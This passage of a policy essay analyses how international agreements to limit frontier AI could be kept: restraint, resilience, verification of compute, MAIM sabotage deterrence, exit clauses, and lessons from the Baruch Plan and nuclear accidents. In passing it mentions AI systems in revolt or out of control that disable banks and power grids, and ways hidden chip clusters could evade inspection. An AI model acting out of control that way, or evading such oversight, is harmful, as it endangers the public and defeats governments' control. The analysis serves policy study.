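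The guarantee would also have to carry over to new AI systems. Since existing systems already help to build later ones, each would have to refuse to help create a successor that lacked it. Patell and Guest point out that this could mean suppressing developers' ability to change a system's goals, an ability that many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents. Governments signing an agreement after a serious incident would have good reason to keep that ability.

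### Measures for the near future and more speculative ones

No single measure is likely to be enough, so Patell and Guest recommend combining several. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents that describe how they intend their systems to behave. The government could require a public process for changing those documents, so that the commitment would be harder to abandon quietly. The government could also appoint military leaders with a record of caution. Diplomats could repeat the commitment to each new set of officials and report whether foreign governments believed it. Statements alone are easy to make, but regular contact would at least give rivals new evidence as intentions change.

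Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to use force, since a president who had to consult it would find it more embarrassing to break a promise. A law requiring consultation would need careful wording to cover AI-enabled attacks. A 2014 bill, which never passed, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest observe that an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end much sooner.

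Some reassuring measures could also cause alarm. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive weapons in Special Access Programs, and in some cases only a few members of Congress receive full information about them. Ending this limit on disclosure for AI-derived weapons would improve oversight, but it might lead foreign governments to think such weapons were close.

Patell and Guest label three further mechanisms as speculative. One is escrow, which would develop the idea of reducible costs by having a third party hold American assets. If the third party returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until the next day to attack. Chips in a foreign data centre would avoid this problem, because the United States could use them remotely for as long as they stayed there. Fast economic growth could make any fixed sum trivial, so Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could be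 historical treasures, which AI would not make more plentiful. A dominant state might also take its assets back by force, although it would have to attack its own rival and the third party at the same time to stop the third party from destroying the assets.

*Active shields*, an idea from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, are weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use for attack. One version could fire only after an enemy had attacked. The shields would have to make up enough of a country's arsenal for its other weapons to pose little threat. They would also have to recognise an attack correctly, even though their owner would have an incentive to fake one and an enemy to hide one. Limiting a missile to certain areas might be easier because the missile would only have to determine its own location.

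The third mechanism, automatic degradation, would disable or destroy important assets if the United States struck first. For example, a switch could cut power to military data centres. A false alarm could then cripple a country that had done nothing wrong. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept limits of this kind today, and do not claim that it should. They discuss such limits for a future in which the danger of preventive war has become severe.

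### How doubt can make restraint sufficient

A rival that was certain the leader would become dominant would need almost complete reassurance. Real governments are probably less certain. Patell and Guest point out that these governments may doubt whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy them. In that case, a modest improvement in trust might be enough to prevent an attack.

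Suppose a rival will attack preventively if it sees more than a 5 per cent risk that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it. The rival puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 0.3, the chance that the leader would then gain it at 0.5, and the chance that the leader would then use it at 0.4. Multiplying these gives a 6 per cent risk, so the rival attacks. If restraint by the leader lowers the estimated chance of use to 0.3, the risk falls to 4.5 per cent and the rival does not attack.

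The rival still thinks there is a three in ten chance that a dominant leader would overrun it. With the first two figures unchanged, the leader only has to reduce the chance of aggression from 40 per cent to just under 33 per cent. If the rival were certain that the leader would gain a decisive advantage, the leader would have to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

A serious incident could remove some of this helpful doubt. If an AI system shut down banks and power stations in several countries, governments might conclude that AI was more powerful than they had thought. Raising the first figure from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the risk from 4.5 to 9 per cent, even though nobody's intentions had changed. The leader would then have to bring the chance of aggression below 17 per cent.

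The same arithmetic shows how reassurance could fail. If ending secrecy about AI-derived weapons lowered the last figure to 0.3 but also led rivals to infer that such weapons were coming, raising the first figure to 0.4, the risk would return to 6 per cent.

Limits on AI development can also reduce the risk. If a cap on training halved the leader's chance of gaining a decisive advantage, from 0.5 to 0.25, the risk would fall to 3 per cent without any additional promise of restraint. A frightened rival would then have a good reason to stay in an agreement, but only while it believed that the leader was obeying the cap. If it suspected secret training, it would raise its estimate of the leader's chance again. Promises of restraint could then give inspectors time to find out whether the suspicion was right.

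Restraint may also be needed only for a limited time. A rival that expects to catch up in eight years needs to be confident of American restraint only for those eight years. Patell and Guest conclude that if adversaries were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them, credible restraint would be difficult, though perhaps possible with major political effort and technical breakthroughs. They think restraint could work well in the more realistic case where adversaries are uncertain about this.

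Patell and Guest's verdict seems reasonable, but it depends on figures that are guesses about other governments' beliefs. They acknowledge that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. Their proposals also concern a single country acting alone. They leave open whether several countries, such as the members of an international agreement, could make stronger commitments together.

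Critics might call such restraint a concession to hostile governments. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would benefit from avoiding a ruinous war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than the ability to win.

### The objection that such trust is impossible

In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reject relying on trust. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Most military disadvantages are harmful but bearable, whereas this one could let a single country dominate all its rivals. They say, for example, that American assurances about the peaceful use of such a system would not comfort Russia.

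Patell and Guest answer that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could build trust deliberately by showing restraint. The numerical example strengthens this reply, because the rival held back even though it still thought aggression fairly likely. Russia would only have to believe American assurances enough to prefer waiting over war with the United States.

But this reply becomes much weaker once a state clearly has sole control of superintelligence. Two of the three doubts would then be gone, leaving only doubt about the leader's intentions. Patell and Guest admit that credible restraint would then be hard to achieve. Their disagreement with Hendrycks and Khoja is therefore largely about how much certainty governments will have, and how soon. If Fearon's account of nuclear deterrence is correct, rivals would have reason to doubt that superintelligence could bring such dominance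 at all.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) offer another reason to think cooperation is possible. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a Prisoner's Dilemma. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing towards it also risks a great-power war, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. A government that cares about survival should therefore prefer joint restraint to winning the race.

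The difference matters because assurances can solve a trust dilemma. Suppose each of two states values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between them at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If a state thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will hold back, its expected value is 2.4 from holding back and 2.2 from racing, so it holds back. Below 50 per cent, it races. Suppose memories of the incident then fade and racing alone comes to seem worth 5. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does, so trust no longer helps. An assurance that worked soon after a serious incident could therefore fail later even if neither state had broken it.

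### Surviving a rival's lead

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining promises with *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, as an alternative to threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. They could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he treats these commitments as a basis for other measures.

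One of those measures is better intelligence, both on foreign AI programmes and on early signs of misuse or loss of control. Another is continued investment in AI, so that the United States doesn't fall far enough behind to become desperate. The main one is a broad resilience programme that would disperse and harden data centres, protect infrastructure, improve cybersecurity and prepare the public for disruption. An attacker would then have to expect that the United States could still retaliate.

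Mazarr thinks this could work because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. Discoveries need testing and factories take time to build, so a lead in one area might take years to become a practical advantage, and no country could gain complete control at a single moment. In the earlier calculation, this makes the first figure low. Mazarr also sees little sign that either government expects a sudden defeat. American officials assume they are ahead and can remain there, while most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as building the best model. But he accepts that leaders who expected a sudden shift might act dangerously, even if they were wrong.

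His plan would have to change under an agreement that limits frontier AI. Other members could see continued investment as preparation to break the limits, and intelligence-gathering as preparation for an attack. Members could reduce both suspicions by sharing information and directing more of their spending towards defence.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy that depends less on a rival's goodwill. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. It would not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down, but would aim to avoid disaster on the way, however AGI develops, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards.

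Both proposals borrow from the Cold War nuclear stand-off. Mazarr wants the two powers to exchange promises and then make themselves harder to defeat in case the promises fail. Frelinger and Mueller put the ability to survive and respond first. Their approach works better against the type shift problem, because a hardened data centre is useful whoever governs the rival country, but less well against a power shift large enough to overwhelm the defences.

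Resilience is also expensive, and most of the money must be spent before any attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that partial protection may have little value because an attacker can target the weak points that remain. The United States may be able to afford many layers of defence, but a middle-sized member that is thinking of leaving probably cannot.

Resilience also does not always favour an agreement. A country that can survive its rival's lead is safer both as a member and as an outsider, so S and D may rise together. Resilience is most likely to keep a state in the agreement if its greatest fear is that a rival will secretly break the limits while it obeys them, because resilience gives it time to discover the cheating and respond.

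### Protection for weaker states after an incident

A weaker state could ask for several kinds of protection. Foreign specialists might help defend its computer networks before an attack or another AI failure. If those defenses failed, other members might send generators, medical supplies and engineers to restore its banks and power grid. The state could also seek a pledge that they would defend it against an attacker, as NATO's members promise one another, which would be a stronger commitment than the assurance Ukraine received in the Budapest Memorandum.

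Some writers already advocate cyber defence and emergency preparation, but mostly as policies for the United States. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports another RAND exercise, about an AI system in revolt. Participants prioritised rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Mazarr proposes similar preparations for American society. Neither Mazarr nor Patell and Guest propose offering weaker countries such help in return for joining an agreement, or pledging to defend them against AI-enabled attacks.

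A state in this position might value practical help more than a pledge. The wavering member described earlier valued staying at 50 and leaving at 55, with S at 40. Suppose S already includes a 20 per cent chance of an AI-enabled attack or failure that would cause the member a loss of 50, so the expected loss is 10. Cyber defence that halved the chance would raise S by 5, just enough to keep the member. Emergency help that halved the damage would also raise S by 5 if it was certain to come. If the member put the chance of its arrival at 60 per cent, the help would raise S by only 3, and the member would still leave.

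Like economic benefits, the protection would have to depend on membership, or D would rise by 5 as well. Other members could withdraw continuous monitoring and regular software updates if the state left. But these services might require access to the state's most sensitive networks, which a government that feared domination might not want to give to a great power.

A defence pledge would be useful mainly against another state. Fearon worries most that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. An alliance's threats may not deter such people, and would not deter a faulty AI system. Even when a government is responsible, others may struggle to prove it. Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that cyberattacks and sabotage can remain hidden, which weakens any threat to punish the attacker. Allies reluctant to fight could also cite doubt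 about who was responsible as a reason to wait.

Protecting a weaker state could also frighten a rival. Patell and Guest note that the United States justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme partly as help for another country's self-defence, and that it could use a similar argument for an AI-enabled attack. A pledge to defend a small country near China could therefore create the conflict Knopf described between protecting friends and reassuring other states. Support for cyber defence and recovery would carry less of this risk, especially if China helped provide it.

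## The view that verification and penalties hold an agreement together

People who put verification and penalties first want an agreement to depend less on states trusting other governments to deliver aid or protection later. They expect states to obey limits on AI if others would notice them cheating and if leaving would make them worse off. They think aid and promises of protection might help to recruit members but are secondary.

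Both kinds of assurance also work badly if members can cheat in secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that governments may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot check that others are doing the same, because a country that held back alone could fall behind.

### How detection changes the penalty needed

The member with a $400bn economy would gain $3.2bn a year by leaving. Donors have promised it $4bn a year to stay, but the member sees only a 70 per cent chance that they will deliver, so it values the promise at $2.8bn a year. An expected penalty of $0.4bn a year would close the gap. Other members could create that penalty by threatening sanctions that would cost the member $1bn a year, if it saw a 40 per cent chance that they would carry out the threat. Closing the gap with aid instead would cost donors almost $0.6bn a year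 in extra payments. The threat would cost the other members nothing as long as it worked, but imposing sanctions would hurt them too.

This calculation covers open departure, which everyone can see. A state that broke the limits in secret would gain the same $3.2bn and keep its aid too. If others caught it, it would lose aid worth $2.8bn and face a penalty. Suppose it keeps that year's gain either way. Cheating then does not pay if

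d(2.8 + F) ≥ 3.2

where d is the chance of detection and F is the penalty the state expects once others have caught it, in billions of dollars. If detection is certain, F has to be only 0.4, as with open departure. At an 80 per cent chance of detection it has to be 1.2, at 50 per cent 3.6, and at 25 per cent 10. A $10bn penalty would take 2.5 per cent of the country's output, and its government might well doubt that other members would go so far. With better verification, members can rely on penalties small enough for a potential cheat to believe in.

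### A draft agreement built on control of chips

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published a detailed draft agreement along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues believe that building it sooner would probably lead to human extinction. Readers who doubt this may find the measures excessive, but governments could use many of the same mechanisms to enforce milder limits.

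MIRI accepts that governments would not sign the draft today. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, lists an alarming crisis or near miss among the events that could change their minds. It also describes a gradual route in which the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits that other countries could join.

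Under the draft, members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, or individual calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, while smaller ones would need no permission. These limits are strict, since by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, over ten times the ceiling. Members could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

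Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors and put it in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to declare anything. Companies could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models.

The number 16 is connected to the training limits through the time a cluster of that size would need to reach them. At good efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore evade the lower limit fairly easily, but would need a long time to evade the upper one.

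Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Normally, members could buy chips from one another but would refuse to sell them to outsiders. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chip-making equipment, even to members, because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

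Controlling chips would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would struggle to enforce this ban because a few people with ordinary computers could break it.

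A member that suspected a secret site could request a *challenge inspection*, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. Members would also protect employees who reported violations, and offer them asylum if necessary.

The penalties would increase in stages. A government accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If it had broken the rules, the agreement's governing council could demand closer monitoring, require it to give up chips or call for sanctions. If a state was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, which the draft calls *protective actions*. They would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first, except in emergencies. They would also have to publish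 their reasons and stop once the danger was over, and they could not use these actions to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment, and after leaving it would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence. Losing the hardware reduces D, the value of leaving in the participation condition, because a state without its chips gains little from being free to train. The threat of force raises P, the expected penalty.

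Scher and colleagues mention still stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips, or they could keep important data centres in a third country that would confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. They also acknowledge that sanctions can fail. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after an aid deal, the Agreed Framework, collapsed, and it kept building nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

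### Rewards for joining

MIRI would combine penalties with benefits for members. In a post about countries outside the agreement, it proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Wealthier members would give poorer ones technical assistance and share their costs. The founders, including the United States and China, would also do much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive, so that small countries could join more cheaply later.

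These offers are a form of benefit sharing, but much of their value comes from the penalties. Members would not sell AI chips to outsiders and might ban imports of outsiders' AI services. Supervised computing is worth more to a state that cannot get computing power any other way. In the $400bn example, a $4bn package was worth only $3bn if companies would have supplied a quarter of it anyway. Export controls could restore the missing $1bn without extra spending by donors.

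They could also cause resentment. A government that used to buy chips freely might see MIRI's offer as the kind of coercion Dennis and colleagues warned about. It would have reason to stay in the agreement while it had no alternative, but also to finance any foreign company that promised to make chips outside the coalition's control.

### What inspectors can detect

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research on verification and interviewed 18 experts. They divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computers did what their owners claim, and that nobody is running a large project on undeclared ones. A state with a hidden data centre could pass every inspection of its declared facilities. The study describes six methods, or "layers", that could help with both tasks.

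| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their activity for confidential analysis | Engineers have not solved all the technical problems, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
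| Sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Governments would have to build the sensors and the trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and electronic surveillance look for violations | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

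Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one of these methods could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need little new technology, but cheats could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. They still need, among other things, software that can determine from intercepted data whether a data centre did only its declared work, tests that expose data designed to fool a partial re-run, and tamper-proof enclosures for the equipment. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the devices before any government has to depend on them.

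Combining methods of detection reduces the penalty needed. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a secret project. With only one in use, the $400bn member would need to expect a penalty of $5.2bn. If all three were used and worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent, and a penalty of $1.3bn would be enough. But a government that confined the project to a few loyal people might evade all three, so the true chance would be lower.

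Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but the MIRI draft would require inspectors to find much smaller ones. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be found without much trouble, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 could be quite difficult to find. Their draft gives members 120 days to declare every cluster of more than 16 chips, but under their timetable authorities would not register the smallest clusters until the second year.

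This gap matters because even a modest cluster could complete a forbidden training run. By their figures, 1,000 hidden H100s could do it in 12 days, and 100 in less than four months. They also estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Monitoring existing models could be harder still. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If later models can, inspectors would have to examine the tasks people give AI systems as well as look for new training. Scher and colleagues expect this to be more difficult and more invasive, so they want governments to act before developers train such models.

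An agreement signed soon after a serious incident would have to begin with inspectors living near data centres, because secure devices would not be ready. Scher and colleagues expect chip features that could withstand a hostile but cautious government to take two to five years to develop. Fear of another incident might help sustain compliance during those years. If development went well, the devices would be ready at about the time this fear faded.

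### Threats of sabotage without a treaty

Rivals might also restrain each other without signing an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which any nuclear attack would bring nuclear retaliation. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether the state succeeded or lost control of its AI. They might secretly disrupt its training runs or, in an extreme case, attack its data centres. A state that foresaw this response would not make the attempt.

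Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments announce in advance how they would respond to different provocations, build AI data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object to relying on threats to sabotage a rival's project, which they call "unilateral and coercive" (quoted in AI Frontiers). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive state is the one seeking total dominance, and that its rivals are defending themselves. Their reply is reasonable if everyone can recognise a bid for dominance. But a government that thinks it is building a better medical research system will regard sabotage as an unprovoked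 attack, and may strike back.

Recognising such a bid may be hard. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to follow each other's progress than supporters of MAIM admit. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a bid in any given year. Suppose also that an intelligence service detects 80 per cent of bids, but mistakes ordinary AI work for a bid in 10 per cent of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, it would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If its government responded to every alarm with sabotage, about seven in ten attacks would hit a country that was not making a bid.

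Inspections could improve these odds. If they cut the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent, only about one alarm in five would be false. Threats of sabotage would then be much less dangerous, and they could deter a state from expelling the inspectors. The protective actions in MIRI's draft combine inspections and threats in this way.

MAIM also conflicts with the resilience that Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller recommend. A hardened and dispersed data centre can survive an unjustified attack, but its owner has less reason to fear sabotage when making a real bid for dominance. Governments would have to decide whether unjustified attacks or bids for dominance worried them more.

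### How an agreement should end

Members also need to know when the limits will end and how they can leave early. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None sets out criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Most of their exit terms deal with a single state leaving before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

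Those terms vary widely. A party to the Biological Weapons Convention can leave with three months' notice, while the Washington treaty required two years. Many arms-control treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the state itself decides whether they have. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on those grounds, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states.

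Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering out-of-control AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

A fixed term is easy to verify, but reaching the end date does not show that AI has become safe. Finke considers other tests and finds problems with each. Governments could relax the limits after several years without an AI accident, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one. They could rely on a council of experts, but might then disagree with its judgement. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate guide, though researchers do not agree on how much progress would be enough.

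A known end date also weakens deterrence. Near the end, a state that cheats has little future cooperation left to lose. Finke expects developers confident that the limits will lapse to spend the final years preparing to expand. Doubt about whether members will renew the agreement should reduce this problem, but it also makes long-term aid promises harder to plan.

Finke proposes four months' notice for early withdrawal. He has in mind a case where an outsider has bought enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began would be free of the limits by the time the outsider could start training. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about seven in ten had notice periods at least this long. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave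 out the withdrawal clause.

Finke makes leaving quick so that members can respond to an outsider. MIRI's 12-month rule instead allows time to remove a departing member's chips, because Scher and colleagues fear that the member will itself build superintelligence. Under this rule, an outsider that built a data centre in four months could train for eight more before the member had left the agreement, and the member would then have no large clusters of its own with which to compete. MIRI's draft therefore depends on denying chips to outsiders or stopping them by force.

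The longer process would make members less likely to demand more aid by threatening to leave, since leaving would cost them their AI industry. But it might also discourage states from joining. Finke argues that states want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that a state without one is more likely to break the rules. A government that joined in the alarm after an incident might accept terms that its successor found intolerable, and the successor could cheat instead of giving notice.

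### The Baruch Plan

The leading power in a new technology has offered international control with strong penalties before. In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. That June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority should own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security. The authority would inspect other atomic work and promote peaceful uses. Violators would face swift punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

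The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent to work and never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

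One explanation for the refusal is that the penalties, which were meant to make the agreement last, frightened the Soviet government. Most UN members in 1946 were friendlier to Washington than to Moscow, so Soviet leaders could expect countries friendly to the United States to decide whether the Soviet Union had broken the agreement. Without the veto, the Soviet Union could not block that decision.

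The order of steps offers another explanation, which resembles the commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. It could not have forced the Americans to give up those bombs later, and even if they had, they would still have known how to build more. If this was the main obstacle, a credible security assurance might have done more than stricter penalties.

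Or perhaps no terms would have worked. Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Soviet spies had obtained important information about the American design. He could expect to have a bomb within several years, so D was high and rising. The Soviet Union was also secretive, and foreign inspectors would have seen its military industry and its weakness after the war.

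Some critics blame Washington instead. An earlier American report, by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had proposed international ownership without Baruch's demands on punishment and the veto. The United States also tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the talks were under way. These critics suspect that American officials preferred a plan the Soviet Union would reject to one that might have ended their country's atomic monopoly.

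The explanations are compatible, and a single refusal cannot show how much each one mattered. Later events give some support to the explanation based on inequality. Scher and colleagues note that the Soviet Union accepted American inspectors at its missile sites under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. By then it had a vast arsenal, and both sides were giving up weapons. But it also had a different leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the change may have owed as much to him as to equality.

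The Baruch Plan never took effect, so we can't learn from it whether verification and penalties would have kept members in. But it does show that a rival may refuse to join an agreement with strong penalties if it expects to be the one punished. MIRI's draft avoids two of the Soviet objections because the United States and China would both stop large training runs from the start, and both would keep a veto.

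### Can penalties restrain the great powers?

Those vetoes raise the objection that the whole approach restrains weak states more than strong ones. The United States and China would be the first members of the draft's governing council, which could act only if both agreed. Either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules, while a smaller member could not.

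The sums involved support the same conclusion. The $0.4bn penalty that kept the smaller member in the agreement was 0.1% of its output. The $20tn economy described earlier has no richer state to compensate it, so keeping it in would take an expected penalty of $160bn a year. Few coalitions could impose that without severely harming themselves.

Supporters can reply that the two powers would not depend on the council to restrain each other. Under the draft, each would run its own verification programme and receive all the information the agreement's technical body collected. Any member could also take protective action without the council's prior approval, although the council would review it afterwards. Most importantly, either power could abandon the limits if the other cheated.

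This last threat could be very effective. In the earlier example of two racing states, joint restraint was worth 4 a year to each, a race was worth 1, and racing alone came to seem worth 5 once memories of the incident had faded. Suppose both states value next year's benefits at nine-tenths of this year's. Permanent joint restraint is then worth 40 to each. A state that raced alone for one year before its rival noticed and joined in would get 5 that year and 9 from all later years, or 14 in total. Cheating would be worthwhile only if the rival failed to notice for about 14 years.

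The reply holds only if the rival can still catch up when it discovers the cheating. If two years of secret work gave the cheat a decisive strategic advantage, the rival could no longer punish it by racing, and the cheat would have no reason to fear sanctions either. The great powers would then need inspectors who could find a hidden project within months, and governments willing to act on what they found.

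## Do serious incidents produce lasting cooperation?

Aid, security guarantees and inspections can sustain an agreement only if governments have made one. People who favour these measures usually assume that a serious incident would lead governments to do so. Nuclear power offers a fairly direct test of that assumption. Its three best-known accidents involved similar technology and the same international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but governments responded to them very differently.

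### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault, made worse by operators' mistakes, led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Very little radioactivity escaped and nobody died immediately, but about 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators introduced stricter training and emergency planning. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants, compared their performance and put pressure on the badly run ones. Other governments studied the accident and reviewed their own plans but signed no treaty. The accident had harmed nobody abroad, and the United States could correct the failures by itself.

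The reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 contaminated land as far away as Scandinavia and Germany. Soviet leaders kept quiet until workers at a Swedish power station detected high radiation two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. They gave a full account only in late August, at an IAEA meeting in Vienna. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two binding conventions. The Convention on Early Notification requires a state to warn others of an accident that could send harmful amounts of radioactivity across its borders. The Convention on Assistance sets out how states ask for emergency help and how others provide it.

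Negotiators could work this fast because they built on work done after Three Mile Island. That accident had produced no agreement of its own, but in the years that followed, the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on mutual assistance, which the negotiators turned into treaties in 1986. Nuclear operators also used the American institute as their model when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989.

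On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's regulator gave the accident the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl's. That September, the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety that could have required costly improvements at existing plants. The United States opposed it, and in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

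| Accident | Harm across borders | Attribution | Existing institutions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost none | Clear: equipment faults and operators' errors | IAEA, with voluntary safety standards | No treaty; voluntary IAEA safety reviews from 1982 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout over much of Europe | Clear after Sweden's measurements, though Moscow delayed a full account | IAEA, with guidelines on warning and assistance | Two binding conventions in five months |
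| Fukushima, 2011 | Traces of radioactivity abroad, little harm | Clear: a tsunami and poor protection against it | IAEA, both Chernobyl conventions and the Convention on Nuclear Safety | A non-binding action plan |

The IAEA existed in all three cases, so its existence can't explain why they ended differently. Whether harm crossed borders and what the law already covered both fit the outcomes better. In 1986 no general treaty required a government to warn its neighbours, but by 2011 treaties already covered the most obvious needs.

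How much states must give up may matter as much. Most governments don't expect to have a nuclear accident, so agreeing to warn others of one is a small commitment. Rebuilding old reactors is expensive for every state that has them. An agreement capping AI training would be more like the failed Swiss proposal than the Chernobyl conventions, because its members would have to give up something valuable every year.

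### Conditions for an agreement

Comparing these accidents with other crises suggests five conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

- An international body with technical expertise can already summon governments and draft a text.
- Experts can show clearly what caused the harm.
- The harm reaches several countries, so that their governments share an interest in preventing another incident.
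- The governments whose consent matters have compatible aims at the time.
- Someone has already worked out a solution that governments can adopt quickly.

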